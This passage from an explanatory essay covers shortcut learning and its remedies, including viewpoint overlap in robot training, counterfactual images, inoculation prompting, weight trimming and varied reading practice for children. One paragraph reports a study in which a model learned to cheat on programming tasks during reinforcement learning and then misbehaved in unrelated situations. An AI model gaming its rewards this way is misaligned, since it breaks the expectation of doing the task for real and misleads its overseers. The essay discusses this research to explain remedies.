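where *C* adds up the variety of instructions and of viewpoints in both datasets, in bits. If each dataset has one instruction and one viewpoint, *C* is 0 and the link is 1. With two equally common instructions and two equally common viewpoints in each, *C* is 4 and the link is 0.5. With four of each, it is a third.

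Variety within separate datasets therefore weakens the link but never removes it. The viewpoint always identifies an item's dataset, which gives exactly one bit of information about the instruction however large *C* becomes. The link weakens only because that bit becomes a smaller share of the total as *C* grows. The link can reach zero if the datasets overlap.

A test with a real robot arm suggests that a small overlap in the training data is enough to remove the shortcut. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned the robot-control model π0 on two objects, each filmed from its own viewpoint. When they asked for one object from the other's viewpoint, the robot succeeded 20% of the time, and human judges rated its reliance on the shortcut at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. After they added recordings of a third object from both viewpoints, success rose to 75% and the shortcut score fell to 0.

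The first two objects were still tied to their viewpoints, so most of the original regularity remained. But each viewpoint now went with two possible tasks, and the robot could only determine which one to do from the instruction. Generated images also helped when a new recording was too expensive. Adding an artificial version of each recording from the other viewpoint raised success to 55% and lowered the shortcut score to 0.15.

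Adding variety made things worse when it was tied to the task. In simulation, the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint. A small robot model that had previously had some success on new combinations then had none. The images varied more, but the viewpoint now perfectly predicted the task.

Another approach is to use the model's own errors to choose which evidence to vary. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, search each training image for regions whose removal would make the network switch to a wrong class. They blur or fill in those regions and train the network on the altered image with its original label. A network that recognises a swan only by its head, for example, must then learn to use the neck and wings as well. With the image network CLIP, this improved accuracy by 5.7% on ordinary photographs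 and by 18% on a test of paintings, cartoons and other renditions.

These altered images are *counterfactual examples*, items changed in one respect to show what the answer should depend on. The method can't distinguish a shortcut from part of the skill, so it may remove a swan's head, which is good evidence of a swan. It encourages the network to use more of the image, which helps only if the remaining evidence is relevant. If the altered image showed little but water, keeping the label "swan" would teach the network to rely on the background. Chen and colleagues try to prevent this by rejecting alterations that change the meaning of the image too much.

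### Leaving the examples alone

Two further remedies keep the training examples as they are, and one of them changes the prompt. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), which trained the model that associated ambiance with favourable reviews, proposes asking for the unwanted behaviour during fine-tuning and dropping the request afterwards. For example, a training prompt might tell the model to give higher ratings to reviews that mention ambiance. In four kinds of task, models trained this way later showed less of the unwanted behaviour, with little loss of the skill.

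Cue competition offers a simple explanation. If the request already makes the model favour reviews that mention ambiance, little error is left for training to correct, so training has less effect on how the model behaves without the request. Consistent with this, the paper found that requests worked better when they brought out the behaviour more strongly before training.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) later tested the method on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning and then began to misbehave in unrelated situations. When the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable, the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared, but the model still learned to cheat. The method also requires a developer to know the unwanted behaviour well enough to describe it.

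The other remedy alters the model after training. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) subtract a model's original weights from its fine-tuned ones to get a table of changes for each part of the network. They then use singular value decomposition, a standard method, to split each table into simple patterns ranked by size. They keep only the largest patterns and add them to the original weights.

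They tried this on three language models and four classification tasks. In one task, comments that mentioned certain social groups were more often labelled toxic, and in the other three, shared words suggested the answer. They measured the gap in accuracy between items that fit the shortcut and items that contradict it. Keeping between 5% and 20% of the patterns reduced this gap by 23% to 68% and lowered accuracy by less than two points. The abstract mentions a fivefold reduction, but a 68% cut is roughly threefold. Keeping the smallest patterns instead quickly destroyed accuracy, and low-rank adaptation, which restricts the changes from the start, did not give the same benefit.

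Sun and Troitskii suggest that fine-tuning stores the skill mainly in the large patterns and the shortcut in the small ones. They acknowledge that trimming may instead partly return the model to its state before fine-tuning, when it didn't have the shortcut. That is clearly what happened in a film-review task where a marker appeared on every negative review and no positive one. The fine-tuned model scored about 51% on a balanced test. As the researchers trimmed more, its accuracy rose to the original model's 87%, so the best result came from undoing the fine-tuning.

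Trimming is therefore least promising where the cue dominates what the model learns, as in the networks that LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed. Trimming itself uses no group labels, but the researchers still needed a test with labelled groups to measure the gap and choose how much to trim.

### Varying the letters, regrouping the books

Reading teachers face the same choice between similar and varied material. To teach the short *a*, a teacher could use "hat", "ham" and "had", or "hat", "sad" and "clap". Although the similar words look easier, they all begin with *h*, so under the delta rule the learner would partly associate the vowel's sound with that letter.

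Apfelbaum, Hazeltine and McMurray (2013), in *Statistical Learning in Reading*, found that children learned vowel patterns better when the irrelevant letters in practice words varied. The advantage held for both practised and new words, and on both familiar and new tasks. This is the closest parallel in children to randomising a cue, because both groups practised reading words and differed only in the irrelevant letters they saw. The study concerns cues inside words, though, so it isn't direct evidence about pictures.

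A school that already owns levelled books can also change what children practise by selecting and regrouping them. In *Enhancing Opportunities for Decoding and Knowledge Building Through Beginning Texts*, Hiebert (2024) started with 150 levelled books from the middle of first grade and kept the 77 in which at least 11% of the words had a long vowel spelled as in "team" or "late". She sorted these by topic, and 50 fitted five themes, such as the sea or food. In a sample of the regrouped books, 16% of the words had these spellings, compared with 11% in a decodable series and 9% in an ordinary levelled one. Words that children seldom know by age seven were also less common in the regrouped books than in the decodable series. But 29% of the words in the regrouped books had short vowels or simple endings such as "me", compared with 39% in each of the other two series.

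Hiebert cites three studies in which children who read regrouped levelled books did better than comparison groups. In a 1992 study, two groups of first-graders used the same levelled books, but one group's teachers chose them from lists ordered by vowel pattern. After six months, that group was better at reading words and passages. In a 2005 study, children who read regrouped books did better than those in a district's usual reading programme. Hiebert was an author of both the 1992 and 2005 studies.

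The third, by Ehri and colleagues in 2007, found that children scored higher with regrouped levelled books than with decodable ones. But the children with levelled books were tutored individually, while the others were taught in small groups, so the books may not have caused the difference. Together, the studies suggest that regrouping is a reasonable way to use books a school already owns, but they don't show that it works better than using decodable text.

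Regrouping also leaves some old cues in place. In one of the regrouped books, a question about who made the marks in the sand is followed by "A snake made these marks in the sand." A child who has just heard the question and can see a snake in the picture needs to read very little of the answer. Sorting by topic may make guessing easier, since a child on her third book about snakes can recognise "snake" from its first letter. If every book that week features the same vowel pattern, she can also assume the vowel without looking closely. Mixing in words with other vowels would remove that cue but make the practice less concentrated.

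### What the fixes cost

A cue is often useful outside the training material. People do write exclamation marks when they are enthusiastic, but a model trained on punctuation chosen at random has learned to ignore this cue. The invented words in the logic problems likewise give a model no practice in noticing absurd conclusions. For a child, the equivalent loss would be the habit of checking that a decoded word makes sense, which Shanahan wants schools to teach. A designer can limit the loss by making the cue unreliable only where it competes with the skill. For example, a teacher might cover the picture while a child reads the words, then uncover it to talk about the story.

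In a second simulated task from the robot experiments, the background colour had indicated where to put a block. Scrubbing stopped one small model from taking this shortcut but lowered its success on the original pairings from 95% to 50%, so some of its earlier success must have depended on the background. The fix would look like a mistake on a matched test alone, because that test would show only the drop.

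Early progress can also be slower. Once punctuation carries no information, a model has to learn to judge the content of film reviews before it does better than chance. In reinforcement learning, this delay can leave a model with almost no rewards to learn from.

A designer can give learners early success by making the first items short instead of adding a cue to them. Wang and colleagues found that the number of training steps needed to reach 90% accuracy grew as a power of the length of the longest proofs. In the version with "if-then" and "and", doubling that length multiplied the steps needed by about 2.5 when they lengthened the proofs gradually (an exponent of 1.33), 3.2 when they mixed all lengths from the start (1.70), and 5.1 when they used only the longest (2.36). The short proofs contained no more cues than the long ones, so the easy start did not teach a shortcut.

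Finally, a fix can introduce a new pattern that a network can exploit. Suppose a designer asks a language model to write the 900 extra film reviews in which punctuation contradicts content. If these reviews share a recognisable style, a network can learn to follow the punctuation in ordinary reviews and predict the opposite in the generated ones. It would then score well on the new training set without judging any content. To prevent this, the designer has to also generate reviews in which punctuation matches content, so that the style doesn't reveal which kind a review is. Wang and colleagues took a similar precaution with negation. Their program reverses properties at random in the intact proof as well as in the three it will break, so an added "not" does not mark a wrong answer.
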